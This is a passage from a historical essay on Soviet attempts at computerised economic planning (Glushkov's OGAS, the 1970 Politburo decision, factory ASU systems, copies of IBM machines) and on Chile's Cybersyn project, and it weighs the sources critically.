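The commission's reduced draft went to the government in June 1964. Starovsky opposed it, arguing that Lenin himself had initiated the Central Statistical Administration, that it was coping well with its tasks, and that its figures were sufficient for running the state. Glushkov dismissed these arguments as demagogy, but they persuaded Kosygin. In November the government handed the project for reworking to the Central Statistical Administration, the agency whose accounting OGAS was meant to replace.

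The statisticians took two years to estimate how much computing power was needed. They counted the documents arriving at two remote offices, in Archangelsk and in Nukus in Central Asia, and estimated the arithmetic needed for each digit. Even after multiplying the result by ten, for reasons Glushkov never understood, they concluded that a computer in either place would need to perform only 2,000 operations a second. Because their method measured the existing paperwork, it could not show the value of calculations that nobody had yet been able to do.

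Another commission rejected this version, and the government told Gosplan to start again. According to Glushkov, Gosplan had produced no design by 1968. Instead, it drafted a decree under which each ministry would build its own system, on the assumption that the systems could be connected later. He says everyone was relieved.

News that the Americans were building ARPANET, a network linking research computers, revived the project. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a member of the Politburo, and begged him not to appoint a commission, saying that commissions ruined every project. Kirilenko appointed one anyway, with Glushkov as deputy chair. The chair was Vladimir Kirillin, a deputy prime minister who also headed the State Committee on Science and Technology.

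This time Glushkov concentrated on who would carry out the plan. He proposed a new state committee for improving administration to direct ten to fifteen research institutes, most of which already existed. He says that every member of the commission agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

### The Politburo meeting of 1 October 1970

The Politburo considered the proposal in Stalin's former office in the Kremlin. The two men with the most power to push it through were away. Brezhnev, now general secretary, was in Baku for the fiftieth anniversary of Soviet rule in Azerbaijan, and Kosygin, now prime minister, was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral. Mikhail Suslov, the Party's chief ideologist, presided. Kirillin had already whispered to Glushkov that something had happened, but that he did not know what.

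Kirillin and Glushkov spoke first and answered questions. Garbuzov then described a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer turned on music whenever a hen laid an egg and switched the lights on and off. He said egg production had improved, so the country should automate all its poultry farms before considering a national system. Glushkov laughed, Garbuzov told him off, and Suslov told Garbuzov that he was not chairing the meeting.

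The joke was a weak argument, but it came with a counterproposal. The new committee would shrink to a department of the existing State Committee on Science and Technology, and the government would build a network of computing centres without the economic models. Suslov said they were perhaps making a mistake by not accepting the whole project, but that such a revolutionary change would be hard to carry out then. Glushkov warned that economic trouble would force them to return to the question in the second half of the 1970s. The Politburo adopted the counterproposal.

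The leaders accepted the computers but refused both the models and an independent body to run the system, so historians describe the result in different ways. Peters holds that the Politburo neither fully rejected nor approved OGAS, and Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, calls it "partially rejected".

Glushkov says he learned two years later that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin about the new committee. Garbuzov had told him that the Central Committee would use it to monitor the economic decisions of Kosygin and his government. According to Glushkov, this turned the prime minister against the plan. If so, Kosygin's absence mattered less than it first appears, since he might have opposed the committee even if he had attended. P2P Foundation's wiki entry *OGAS* says that Garbuzov also saw a threat to his own ministry. The entry places the project under the Central Statistical Administration,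 although by 1970 Glushkov wanted a separate committee.

In November Kirilenko summoned Glushkov and told him he was to be Kirillin's first deputy, an appointment already cleared with Brezhnev. Glushkov refused, saying nobody could build even a simple rocket from such a position, let alone a new system for running the economy. After an hour of pressure Kirilenko gave up, and Glushkov settled for scientific supervision of the leading institute.

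The Twenty-Fourth Party Congress, in spring 1971, narrowed the plan further. According to the wiki entry, it was expected to authorise OGAS but endorsed only an expansion of local information systems, which became the ASU that factories and ministries installed during the 1970s. Glushkov recalled that the name OGAS first appeared publicly in the congress proceedings. Before the next congress, officials tried to delete even the name, and he kept it by proposing that ministries build their own systems first and unite them under OGAS later. This was close to the Gosplan scheme he had despised in 1968. He then pursued another plan for a network of computing centres, but it was also short of money and came to nothing.

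### One main witness

Glushkov is the source for nearly everything anyone said at the meeting. Nasser's funeral did take place on 1 October 1970, which fits his account of the setting. The opening of Peters's book, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016), gives the same date and office, but it is a later historian's retelling rather than a second eyewitness account. Glushkov's version of the dialogue also gives him the best lines, and he was dying and angry about the outcome when he recounted it.

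The published transcript contains no Politburo story. Its entries run from 3 to 10 January and end with a discussion of modelling languages. On the network, Glushkov says only that he drew up the project in 1962–64 at Kosygin's personal request and sent it to the government, and that "there were no decisions on it". In Malinovsky's version of the same passage, Glushkov and Fedorenko drew it up together. The order of the material also differs. For example, remarks on training staff appear under 5 January in the transcript and 9 January in the book, so somebody rearranged the text.

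Malinovsky did not necessarily invent the scene. He dates the OGAS story to 10 and 11 January, and the transcript has no entry for 11 January. In his last entry, Glushkov mentions OGAS and promises, "I will discuss this further", but never does so in the transcript. The most likely explanation is that a recording is missing. The transcript's introduction also says that a Kiev journalist, V. Krasnikov, gave Malinovsky his own notes of conversations with Glushkov, which may have supplied some of the text.

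Some of Glushkov's other claims are unreliable. He says his team was the first in the world to propose a computer network, although Kitov had published the idea in 1958 and later worked as Glushkov's deputy in Moscow. He suspects the CIA used disinformation to turn the Central Committee against computers, but offers no evidence. He blames a sceptical article by the economist Boris Milner for harming his proposal, but *Izvestia* printed it in March 1972, seventeen months after the Politburo had decided. His account of Kosygin's suspicion of the new committee is second-hand, since he heard of it two years later and does not say from whom.

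The administrative outcome is better established than the conversation. The new committee was never formed, the ministries built separate systems, and the national network was never built.

### Four explanations

The Soviet Union was short of computers. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, cites a count from January 1970 that found 5,500 working computers there, against 62,500 in the United States and 24,000 in Western Europe. OGAS would have needed machines for 20,000 local centres, nearly four times as many as the country had. Soviet factories built only about 350 of the best domestic model, the BESM-6, in twenty years. Glushkov adds that Soviet designers had built computers only for science, while the planning agencies still used mechanical calculators of a 1939 type.

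The shortage of computers would have delayed OGAS for years and might have ruined it, but it does not explain the decision of 1970. If the leaders had thought computers were the obstacle, they could have kept the models, which cost comparatively little, and postponed the network. Instead they kept the network and set the models aside. Starovsky argued that the country did not need new information, not that it lacked computers.

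The second explanation, that ministries guarded their information, fits better. Starovsky defended his agency's figures, and Gosplan's decree let each ministry keep its own system. Gerovitch writes in Baltic Worlds that the few organisations with computers did not share those either. But Garbuzov was worried about more than data. In Glushkov's account, he warned Kosygin about a committee that would monitor the government, so the quarrel in 1970 was about who would supervise whom.

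Glushkov found a small version of the same problem in his own institute. His procedure for allotting rooms used standard amounts of space, rankings and spot checks of randomly chosen rooms. It worked almost automatically and left a deputy only to sign the result, which is level 3. He also tried to teach his deputies to delegate decisions, but they would not give up the allocation of flats, although they were loyal colleagues with nothing against computers. Housing, he says, was a question of "real power in the institute".

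The armed forces refused to share their computers at least twice, first in response to Kitov's Red Book and again in the mid-1960s, when economists asked the Defence Ministry to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry replied that it received as much money for technology as it asked for and the economists received none. It added, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Gerovitch takes the exchange from the memoirs of Fedorenko, whose Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow was supposed to develop the national system. Fedorenko was also on the losing side, and he published the memoirs in 1999, three decades later.

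The refusal hurt the institute badly. Its own building was not ready until the mid-1970s, and its first network had only two machines. The staff linked a slow Ural-14B, which the institute had put in a high school, to a BESM-6 at their Leningrad branch to run a few simulations that the Ural could not handle alone. Soon the institute dropped the information system from its programme and worked on mathematical models of an optimal economy, which needed much less equipment and no outside permission.

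The military's refusal therefore ruled out the cheapest way to build a civilian network. It explains what happened to Kitov and much of what happened to Fedorenko, but it does not explain well the Politburo's 1970 decision on Glushkov's plan. That plan had its own centres and budget, and by Glushkov's account nobody at the Politburo meeting mentioned military computers.

The last explanation is opposition from economists who wanted to give enterprises more freedom and judge them by profit. Glushkov names Evsei Liberman, Viktor Belkin and Aleksandr Birman among those who openly opposed him from 1964. He says economists told Kosygin, the prime minister, that their reform would cost no more than the paper for printing the decree, while OGAS would cost 20 billion roubles. Kosygin launched an economic reform in 1965, and Glushkov recalls that Kosygin then became unhappy with him.

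That is a good explanation for the lost years after 1964. Some of the economists also had a serious objection, because they did not want central control to become more efficient. But a commission of ministers still backed OGAS at the end of the decade, and it was then stopped by a finance minister defending the existing order. Glushkov hinted that his critics were disloyal, since many of them later emigrated, but that has no bearing on whether they were right.

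### Gerovitch and Peters

Gerovitch's main study of the subject, *InterNyet* (2008), attributes the reformers' difficulty to the tool they chose. In a conclusion quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), he writes that the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". The network was meant to change the same people who would operate it. They didn't need to reject it, because they could review and revise it until it no longer threatened them.

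In Baltic Worlds he describes the same process, in which officials wore down the economic reform with reviews and reorganisations. Once the reform had faded, a national network no longer had a definite purpose. He contrasts this with ARPANET, which began with the modest aim of sharing computers among research groups. That aim did not require anyone to give up authority over an industry.

Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), stresses rivalry among agencies. The Soviet state was formally a single hierarchy, but its ministries competed for money, staff and influence with few rules to restrain them. The American network had a public sponsor and researchers who cooperated. In Peters's words, "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, he also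 blamed the design itself, calling it "untenably comprehensive". Danny Yee, who reviewed Peters's book, emphasizes that point more and treats OGAS as a huge project that depended on reforming the whole economy.

The two historians helped each other. Peters recalls that Gerovitch sent him a draft of *InterNyet* in 2008, and Gerovitch thanks Peters in *Baltic Worlds* for sharing archival findings. Their agreement on the facts is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

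The explanations differ on what might have saved the project. If rivalry between the agencies was the problem, a strong enough patron could have forced them to cooperate, as Glushkov believed. He complained that the rocket designer Korolev and the nuclear physicist Kurchatov could each go straight to a Politburo member who settled their disputes, while he had nobody. If Gerovitch is right, a patron would have helped only up to a point, because the system would also have changed the leaders' own work.

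The 1970 decision supports both readings. Garbuzov's manoeuvre against the new committee, and its reduction to a department of an existing one, look like the rivalry that Peters describes. The removal of the economic models is harder to explain as rivalry, because the Politburo stood above all the ministries and could have assigned the models to any of them, yet it kept the computers and assigned the models to nobody. Gerovitch's explanation fits that removal better, though it would be firmer if it rested on minutes of the meeting as well as on Glushkov's memory.

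## Soviet computer systems that were installed, and what they changed

While OGAS was never built, Soviet factories and ministries installed thousands of separate automated control systems (ASU). The term covered almost anything from a payroll program to equipment that regulated a furnace. The fullest account in English is the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor compiled largely from Soviet journals, newspapers and statistics. These sources carried many complaints from managers and engineers, so the report isn't just propaganda, but it depends on what Soviet editors were willing to print.

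### How many systems, and of what kind

According to official figures, 8,662 systems started work between 1966 and 1985.

| Years | Enterprises, regional bodies and data offices | Ministries | Control of industrial processes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 225 | 19 | 170 | 414 |
| 1971–75 | 1,577 | 168 | 564 | 2,309 |
| 1976–80 | 976 | 92 | 1,306 | 2,374 |
| 1981–85 | 894 | 60 | 2,611 | 3,565 |
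| Total | 3,672 | 339 | 4,651 | 8,662 |

The state spent about 1 billion roubles on the programme in 1966–70, 3 to 5 billion in 1971–75 and 6 billion in 1976–80, and planned to spend 11 billion in 1981–85. That makes 21 to 23 billion over twenty years, compared with the 20 billion over fifteen years that Glushkov had requested for OGAS. The government therefore did find money on that scale, but spent it on systems that mostly did not connect to each other.

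Individual enterprises installed 838 management systems in 1971–75, 296 in 1981–85, and 31 in 1987. Process control grew instead, making up almost three-quarters of new systems in 1981–85. When a controller keeps a boiler at the right pressure, everyone agrees on the goal, the instrument takes its own reading, and no official loses influence. This is probably part of the reason process control spread more easily than computerised management.

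Few factories had a management system. The contractor's figure is 8.4 per cent of the country's 44,000 industrial enterprises, but this is too high because it counts all 3,672 systems in the table, and about 2,000 of those belonged to regional bodies and data-processing offices. Without them the share is below 4 per cent. Large plants were over-represented, so the enterprises with systems accounted for a higher share of output. CNN Money (1985) quotes a similar estimate to the contractor's from the American researcher William McHenry, that 3,300 enterprises had mainframes in 1984, but this adds little support because the contractor relied heavily on McHenry's work.

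### Inside a car factory

The Moskvich car works in Moscow left unusually good records of its computer system. Kondrateva (2025), in *EVM i upravlenie*, used the computing centre's reports for 1972–77, the last years for which they survive. The works had about 1,200 kinds of form and filled in more than 5 million copies a year. Clerks wrote roughly a million characters a day just to track parts, and were not allowed to use carbon paper for the slips that went with parts from shop to shop.

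Work on the system began in 1967 with a Minsk-22, a Soviet computer that did 5,000 to 6,000 operations a second. The first stage, in 1971, recalculated the plan every quarter, which was too slow for managers to react to changes on the shop floor. The second stage, from 1975, was meant to produce a monthly plan for making and handing over parts, on machines about a hundred times faster. Most of the computing time went on planning production, counting finished cars and materials, and working out wages.

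The car ministry set the production programme, and the computer broke it down into parts and operations. Managers still received most of their information by the old routes, so they could disregard the computer's version. That puts the system at level 1 of the delegation scale for accounts and level 2 for the parts plan. In 1976 the works also used its computers for assembly-line alerts and real-time quality checks. Computer time spent on the quality checks rose from 827 hours in the first half of the year to 2,037 in the second, when downtime was also highest. Staff turnover and a shortage of programmers and supplies caused much of the downtime.

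By 1971 the system had cost more than 720,000 roubles and saved about 350,000. A book co-written by Kolomnikov, one of the plant's computer engineers, says the investment would pay for itself in 1.3 years. But Kolomnikov calculated that each rouble invested returned 20 to 40 kopeks a year, which implies a payback period of two and a half to five years. The computing centre grew from 186 people in 1972 to 329 in 1977.

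The showpiece was the television factory in Lviv, where Glushkov helped to build the system. Its computer monitored production so closely that it could calculate to the minute when supplies were needed, but suppliers planned deliveries only to within three or four months. However good the program was, it could only schedule the parts that the factory had. According to the CIA report, the working time lost at the factory barely changed.

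### Copying IBM

The shortage of computers had changed Soviet policy before most of these systems existed. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, use declassified documents to show that by 1967 the leadership had accepted experts' advice that its earlier efforts had failed and that the gap with the West was still growing. Leading scientists offered alternatives, but the leadership adopted the Ministry of the Radio Industry's plan to copy American machines.

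The usual evidence that the Soviet Union had far fewer computers than the United States is a count from January 1970, which found about eleven American computers for every Soviet one. The Digital Antiquarian's *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* repeats the count without naming its source, which may be either a Rand Corporation study or a *Scientific American* article, both from 1970, that it also quotes. The exact numbers are uncertain, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to close the gap.

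The copies were based on IBM's System/360, introduced in 1964. Its machines came in many sizes and all ran the same programs, so whoever copied the machines could also use the software. In 1970 the Soviet Union and six of its allies agreed to build the copies together under the name Ryad, and the first models appeared in Moscow in May 1973. Over the next five years the countries made about 5,000, while IBM sold about 35,000 of the originals. Ryad's yearly production never exceeded a third of its goal.

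For a factory that wanted any computer at all, copying IBM's machines was probably a better choice than developing another original design. Soviet designers had already come close to the Western state of the art with the BESM-6, but factories built it only in small numbers. The country's weakness was in production, which a new design would not have fixed. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said of the decision to copy that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, agrees with him, because copying made Soviet progress depend on Western decisions. By 1985 the leading Soviet machines were copies of models that IBM had stopped making six to ten years earlier.

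Western governments restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee, COCOM. Cappiello links the Soviet decision to an American move, within months of it, to license low-performance computer production lines for Eastern Europe. The timing is suggestive, but the documents that Bodrova and Kalinov describe contain enough domestic reasons to explain the decision. Export controls did more damage later. The United States tightened them from 1979, and by the mid-1980s Western firms could sell the Soviet Union 8-bit microcomputers but not 16-bit ones. Soviet engineers could obtain drawings of newer chips, but their factories lacked the equipment to make them, and the controls made that equipment hard to buy.

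The copies limited what an ASU could do. The most common mainframes broke down about once a week, and the radio ministry serviced fewer than 40 per cent of the computers it made. Large disks and terminals were scarce, so nearly all factory systems processed work in batches. If a foreman found a way to make a part with less metal, the computer kept planning with the old figure until somebody changed the official norm.

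### Why the systems never joined up

Gerovitch, in Nautilus, blames the ministries, which were reluctant to share information or power, so each ended up with its own incompatible system. Incompatibility is a weaker explanation after 1973, because the Ryad models could run one another's programs. Poor telephone lines were still an obstacle, and many of the few factories that did link up used expensive dedicated lines. But by the mid-1980s, according to the CIA's contractor, hardware and software were no longer users' main complaint.

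Factories' incentives hadn't changed. They had to request metal 125 days before the new year, but most learned what they would be making only about a month before it, so they entered estimates into the computer and padded them for safety. Padding was easier when a clerk could blame an arithmetic mistake. A linked system would have exposed the difference between the metal a plant requested and the metal it used, and could have revealed wages paid for days when no work was possible. Factories therefore kept separate files for each department, which allowed contradictory figures to survive. Leonid Volchkevich, a specialist in automating machine-building, later wrote that in these conditions an ASU could only replace ordinary deception with electronic deception.

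The Barnaul radio factory, which had one of the best-known systems in the country, gave its ministry accurate computer calculations of what it needed, but the ministry kept cutting the factory's requests.

### Did computers multiply the paperwork?

Gerovitch claims in Nautilus that the annual number of documents grew from 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every Soviet citizen. He gives no source for either number.

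The starting figure of 4 billion documents a year looks much too low. The Soviet government counted about 580,000 enterprises and institutions that needed computing for management, so each would have averaged about 6,900 documents. Yet one Moscow electrical plant had more than 8,000 in its annual plan alone, and 800 factories like Moskvich would have produced all 4 billion. The later figure averages about 1.4 million per organisation. That is high, since most were far smaller than Moskvich, but it is less obviously wrong.

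The two figures probably count different things. The smaller might cover only the papers that organisations sent to one another, and the larger every form that anybody filled in. Computers could hardly have caused a 200-fold rise. The Central Statistical Administration served about 91,000 organisations, and in 1982 it used computers for only 13 per cent of the information they sent. Paperwork may well have grown, but the factor of 200 doesn't measure the increase.

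### Computers at Gosplan

Gosplan had its own project, the automated system of plan calculations. Nakae, in *Information Systems in Soviet Economic Planning and Management*, dates its second stage to 1978–85 and describes sets of calculations, called central task complexes, that used balance models. These models probably served the same purpose as Gosplan's paper balances. This use is level 1, or level 2 if the staff ran several variants and chose among them.

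Faster balancing would have saved Gosplan much labour without changing where its targets came from. In the mid-1980s planners still worked mainly "from the achieved level", taking what a factory had already produced and raising it. A computer that found a much better plan was of little use to them. In one case, specialists worked out how to make steel pipes with less metal. Their plan worsened the mills' performance figures and did not give customers the range of pipes they needed, and Gosplan rejected it.

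### Did the plans get better?

The official counts cover systems that were declared ready, and the CIA's contractor suspected that some of them barely worked. The counts show where the money went and how far computers spread, but not whether factories planned better. The best evidence on that comes from individual cases.

The Barnaul factory credited optimal planning with a 7 per cent rise in output, and Nikolai Fedorenko, whose institute promoted such methods, said that they cut unit costs by 5 to 7 per cent. But most such figures came from formal calculations of "economic effectiveness", which factories had reason to inflate. Official statistics put the extra annual profit from each rouble spent on automating production at 17 kopeks in 1971–75 and 10 kopeks in 1987, less than for any other kind of technical improvement they list. These figures cover automatic machinery as well as computers,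 so they are only a rough guide to the return on computers.

Many planning models went unused. Of 22 written for the construction industry, two had found practical use a decade later. In the oil industry, computers produced optimal work plans that were unrelated to the ministry's targets, and workers followed the targets because their bonuses depended on them. A Soviet article of 1985 attributed the problem to "two planning mechanisms", the one in the official instructions, for which programmers had built their systems, and the one people actually used.

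The fishing ministry had more success by aiming for a smaller improvement. It let trawler captains choose trip plans that were 3 to 4 per cent better than the traditional ones, though 7 to 8 per cent worse than the best the computer could find. The program could already calculate the best plan, but its designers were waiting to introduce it until captains and officials had a reason to want it.

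## Chile's Cybersyn: participants' records and one test in a strike

Soviet factories installed thousands of computer systems that seldom exchanged data. In 1971 Chile's government set out to link its nationalised industry to a single computer, the only one it could spare. The project was called Cybersyn, from cybernetics and synergy. In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), the historian of technology Eden Medina describes how a Chilean team guided by the British consultant Stafford Beer modelled the factories and built a network to carry their figures to the government. Medina interviewed participants about thirty years later and worked through Beer's papers. She spoke mostly to engineers, designers and officials, and the workers Beer wanted the system to serve appear mainly in other people's descriptions.

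### Why Flores wrote to Beer

Salvador Allende, who became president in November 1970, wanted to make Chile socialist while keeping elections, the rule of law and a free press. He regarded state ownership of the main industries as the first step. By the end of 1971 the state ran more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies. Workers had seized some factories against Allende's wishes, and according to Medina fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year were on the government's own list.

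The government sent in managers called interventors. The coalition's parties divided these posts equally, whether or not each party had enough competent people, and in some plants workers would not listen to a manager from a rival party. Officials in Santiago could not easily find out what the factories were doing, because national economic statistics took about six months to collect.

This problem fell to the State Development Corporation, CORFO. Its general technical manager, Fernando Flores, was a 28-year-old engineer who as a student had worked on the Chilean projects of Beer's consulting company and had read Beer's books. Beer, who had no degree, had made his career in the British steel industry. He read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950 and spent the next two decades applying its ideas to running companies. In July 1971 Flores wrote to Beer that he could now apply such ideas "on a national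 scale" and asked for advice. Beer offered to give up any of his contracts to take part. He arrived in November and was paid $500 a day.

Flores met little resistance at the start. "I didn't need to convince people," he told Medina, because the project cost very little for an agency as large as CORFO. He could begin with his friends and his own agency's money, whereas OGAS needed the consent of ministries whose figures it would have exposed.

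Beer still needed the president's support. On 12 November he explained the plan to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and easily followed the comparisons with the nervous system. Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer came to the top of his diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, el pueblo" (the people). Every retelling of this scene relies on Beer's account, though Medina also interviewed Roberto Cañete, who interpreted at the meeting.

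### Ashby's law and the viable system model

Beer's theory starts from the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Variety is the number of different states a system can be in. According to the law, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to the system it controls. *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of a factory robot that handles seven types of box and so must be able to tell them apart and deal suitably with each.

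In the simplest version, no single response turns two different disturbances into the same result. With D disturbances and R responses, the controller then has to accept that:

number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

An office with three remedies for twelve kinds of trouble will get at least four different outcomes. It would need twelve remedies to be sure of the one outcome it wants.

If a government oversees 150 enterprises, and each is either running normally or in trouble, the sector has 2^150 possible states, a number with 46 digits. No ministry could prepare a response for each. But the manager of one enterprise has only two states to deal with, so it makes sense to leave most troubles to the managers and pass on only those they cannot handle. But this example makes local control look better than it is, because it treats the enterprises as independent. If every textile mill runs short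 of cotton in the same week, one mill can only solve its problem by taking cotton from another, and somebody above the mills has to decide which ones get it.

Beer designed his viable system model to combine local freedom with that kind of central choice. He based it on the human nervous system and believed that every stable organisation has the same five parts. The team applied it to single enterprises and to CORFO itself.

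| System | Its job | In one enterprise | In CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the work and measure it | The plants | Committees for each industrial sector |
| 2 | Carry the measurements between plants and upwards | Information unit | Telex network and computer centre |
| 3 | Keep daily operations running | Director of operations | General management |
| 4 | Plan ahead, and link daily running to policy | Development department | Operations room and economic simulator |
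| 5 | Set the overall direction | The interventor | Senior management |

In normal times systems 1 to 3 run the organisation, and the upper two intervene only when a serious problem lasts too long. Each plant has its own five systems, as does the enterprise that contains it, the sector that contains the enterprise, and so on up to the nation, so each level is supposed to have the same kind of autonomy from the one above it. Beer accepted that this autonomy had limits, and that the top must sometimes sacrifice one division's needs to those of the others.

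Hayek, who had met Beer at a cybernetics symposium in Illinois, had argued that a central office could never gather what people on the spot know. Beer's design mostly avoided that difficulty because each factory sent out only a few figures. But it had no equivalent of the prices Hayek relied on. An alert showed only that something was wrong at a particular mill, and if the mill was short of cotton, somebody still had to find more.

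### The path of one figure

Before a nationalised factory could report daily figures, such as a textile mill's cotton use, engineers visited the plant, drew a flow chart of its production, chose about five of the most important measures, and set a normal range for each. One measure was the share of workers absent that day, which the team treated as an index of "social unease".

Each day staff at the mill typed its figures into a telex machine, a sort of typewriter connected to a telephone line, and a machine in Santiago printed them. Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her 2011 book, that the team found 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought and never installed. Project staff sometimes promised free installation to win over doubtful factory managers.

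The telex network could not feed the computer directly. According to 99% Invisible's *Project Cybersyn*, an American radio documentary, an operator received each message and somebody then entered it into the central machine. The National Computer Corporation, ECOM, had four mainframes and gave the project time on one. The team started on ECOM's best machine, an IBM 360/50, but moved to a less busy Burroughs 3500 when delays exceeded 48 hours.

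The Burroughs ran Cyberstride, a set of programs that compared each new figure with the mill's past figures. Suppose the mill normally uses 100 bales and today reports 80. That could be a one-day interruption, a lasting drop to a new level, or the start of a steady decline. Cyberstride used a Bayesian method, which gives each explanation a probability and revises it as figures come in. Say it starts with 50 per cent for the interruption, 30 for the lasting drop and 20 for the decline, and the next figure is 81. If such a figure would turn up 2 per cent of the time after an interruption, 60 per cent after a lasting drop and 10 per cent during a decline, the three products are:

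0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01; 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18; 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

The lasting drop accounts for 0.18 of the total of 0.21, so its probability rises from 30 to about 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two odd readings are much stronger evidence than one. Late data were so damaging because the program could not recognise a change until the next figure arrived.

Figures inside the normal range went no further. If the mill's figure was outside the range, the design called for an alert, which Beer named an "algedonic" signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. At first only the mill's interventor would receive it, and would have a fixed time to solve the problem in any way they liked. If the figure was still out of range after that, the Cyberstride staff would alert the committee for the textile sector, then CORFO's general management, and finally its senior officials.

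The length of this recovery time determined how free the mill was. If the limit had been an hour, the sector committee would have been running the mill, and if it had been a year, nobody outside would have noticed a crisis until too late. Beer called the choice of limit "designing freedom". Cyberstride was at level 1 on the delegation scale, since it only reported and people made every production decision. The design would have taken only one choice away from managers, which was whether to tell a superior about a lasting problem.

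Staff did not follow this procedure for long, if they ever did. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programming team, recalled that his office ran the figures every afternoon and sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. In Medina's book, as quoted by Shalizi (2022), staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. In both versions the mill lost its head start, which was the main protection of its autonomy.

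Staff also had to keep reminding managers to send their figures. At MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, all work on the system stopped when the interventor who supported it left. Shalizi judges that results came back too late to catch problems early, so busy managers had little reason to send data promptly. This feedback loop made the data worse.

### The simulator and the operations room

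The economic simulator, CHECO, was meant to let officials try out a policy before adopting it. Ron Anderton, a British engineer, did most of the work in England with DYNAMO, a programming tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Such models calculate forward in small steps. For example, next month's stock of shoes is this month's stock plus what factories make minus what shops sell. A Chilean group under Mario Grandi checked Anderton's calculations and sent an engineer to London to study with him. When the team tested the model against national statistics, the results were poor. Beer and his colleagues blamed the delay in the statistics. They may have been right, but they had not yet ruled out a weakness in the model itself.

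CHECO never got beyond the experimental stage. Shalizi found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker consulted CHECO, and he thinks it would have been extremely hard to connect its models to the data arriving by telex.

People remember Cybersyn for its operations room, which looks like a film set. In a 2024 essay on its design, Medina describes a hexagonal room with seven fibreglass chairs in a circle, an odd number to prevent tied votes. Each chair had ten buttons in its right armrest instead of a keyboard, so that ministers and factory workers who could not type could use the room. Beer also said the buttons would remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery", meaning the typist.

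The buttons controlled slide projectors behind the walls, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. Alerts arrived as strips of printed acrylic tape, each with the name of the enterprise, the abnormal figure and an arrow pointing up or down. An attendant stuck each strip on a panel, in the green area for an enterprise-level problem, yellow for the sector and red for the branch of industry. A board with magnets served as a crude substitute for CHECO. The room could therefore show only what staff had prepared beforehand, and it had no direct connection to the computer.

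Allende visited the operations room on 31 December 1972. The summer heat disrupted the electronics, and when he pressed a button the wrong slide appeared. He told the team to keep going. The room was a working prototype by then, but the government never used it to run industry. Medina calls the telex network the only component of Cybersyn that the government used regularly.

### The strike of October 1972

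In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck owners went on strike to stop the government from creating a state-owned rival. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined in. Chile is more than 4,000 kilometres long and depended on trucks, so the strike could have halted the supply of food and fuel. Its organisers also hoped to prepare the way for a coup.

Flores set up an emergency centre in CORFO, and the government extended the telex network beyond industry. Other centres dealt with transport, energy and supplies, all linked to the presidential palace. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Factories reported what they were short of, and local officials reported which roads were open and where trucks were. The centres sent the trucks they controlled to the most urgent places. Gustavo Silva, then in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina in 2003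 that the government had used the network to coordinate about 200 loyal trucks against the 40,000 strikers.

With one truck for every 200 strikers, the government could not have replaced normal transport. It could only move the most important loads, and choosing them well required up-to-date information. Silva's story is therefore plausible, but it rests on one man's memory three decades later, and nobody recorded how much the 200 trucks moved.

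Medina concludes that the telex network helped the government to survive. Shalizi, who takes his facts largely from her book, credits much less to Cybersyn. In his view, the officials made no use of Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle, the main advantage of telex over the telephone was that it left a written record, and telegrams would have worked as well. He also points out that the network did not break the strike, which ended in a political compromise when Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet. Medina reports the same compromise, and Shalizi accepts that the network gave the government time and a better bargaining position, so they disagree mainly about emphasis.

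The strike did not test Beer's theory, because his design did not affect what happened. People in Santiago read the messages and sent out instructions. No filter picked out the few messages that mattered, and enterprises did not have a fixed time to deal with their own shortages before unsolved problems moved up a level. There was feedback, because a dispatcher who learned that a road was blocked could send the truck another way. Medina describes the government's similar use of the network in 1973 as "real-time adaptive management". But a taxi office with a radio does the same thing without relying on Ashby's law.

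Shalizi is right about the theory, but his point about telegrams leaves out the project's preparations. By October the project had taken hundreds of telex machines out of storage, connected factories and trained people to send regular messages to one place. Without Beer and Flores, the government might have had to improvise all this during the strike.

A second truck owners' strike in August 1973 suggests that this contribution was limited. The government again used the network to find trucks and open roads, but better communication could not protect the drivers. Opponents attacked trucks, buses and trains that kept running, and by the middle of the month twenty people had been killed. Other conditions had also worsened by then, so the two strikes are not directly comparable.

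### Coverage by May 1973

The October strike raised the project's standing. Flores believed it was why Allende made him economy minister, and Herman Schwember, another member of the team, wrote to Beer: "The growth of our actual influence and power has exceeded our best imagination." CORFO set up a directorate to connect more firms. Every day its staff used the telex data to produce a report on production, transport and points of crisis, and delivered it to the presidential palace by hand. The figures were several days old, far from the "real time" Beer had promised in his early reports, but much better than six months.

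In May 1973 the government told Congress that the system included 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries, and that these earned half of the sector's revenue. That was more than 100 firms, so the sector had grown to roughly 400. Connected firms earned nearly three times as much on average as unconnected ones, which suggests that the team had sensibly started with the large firms.

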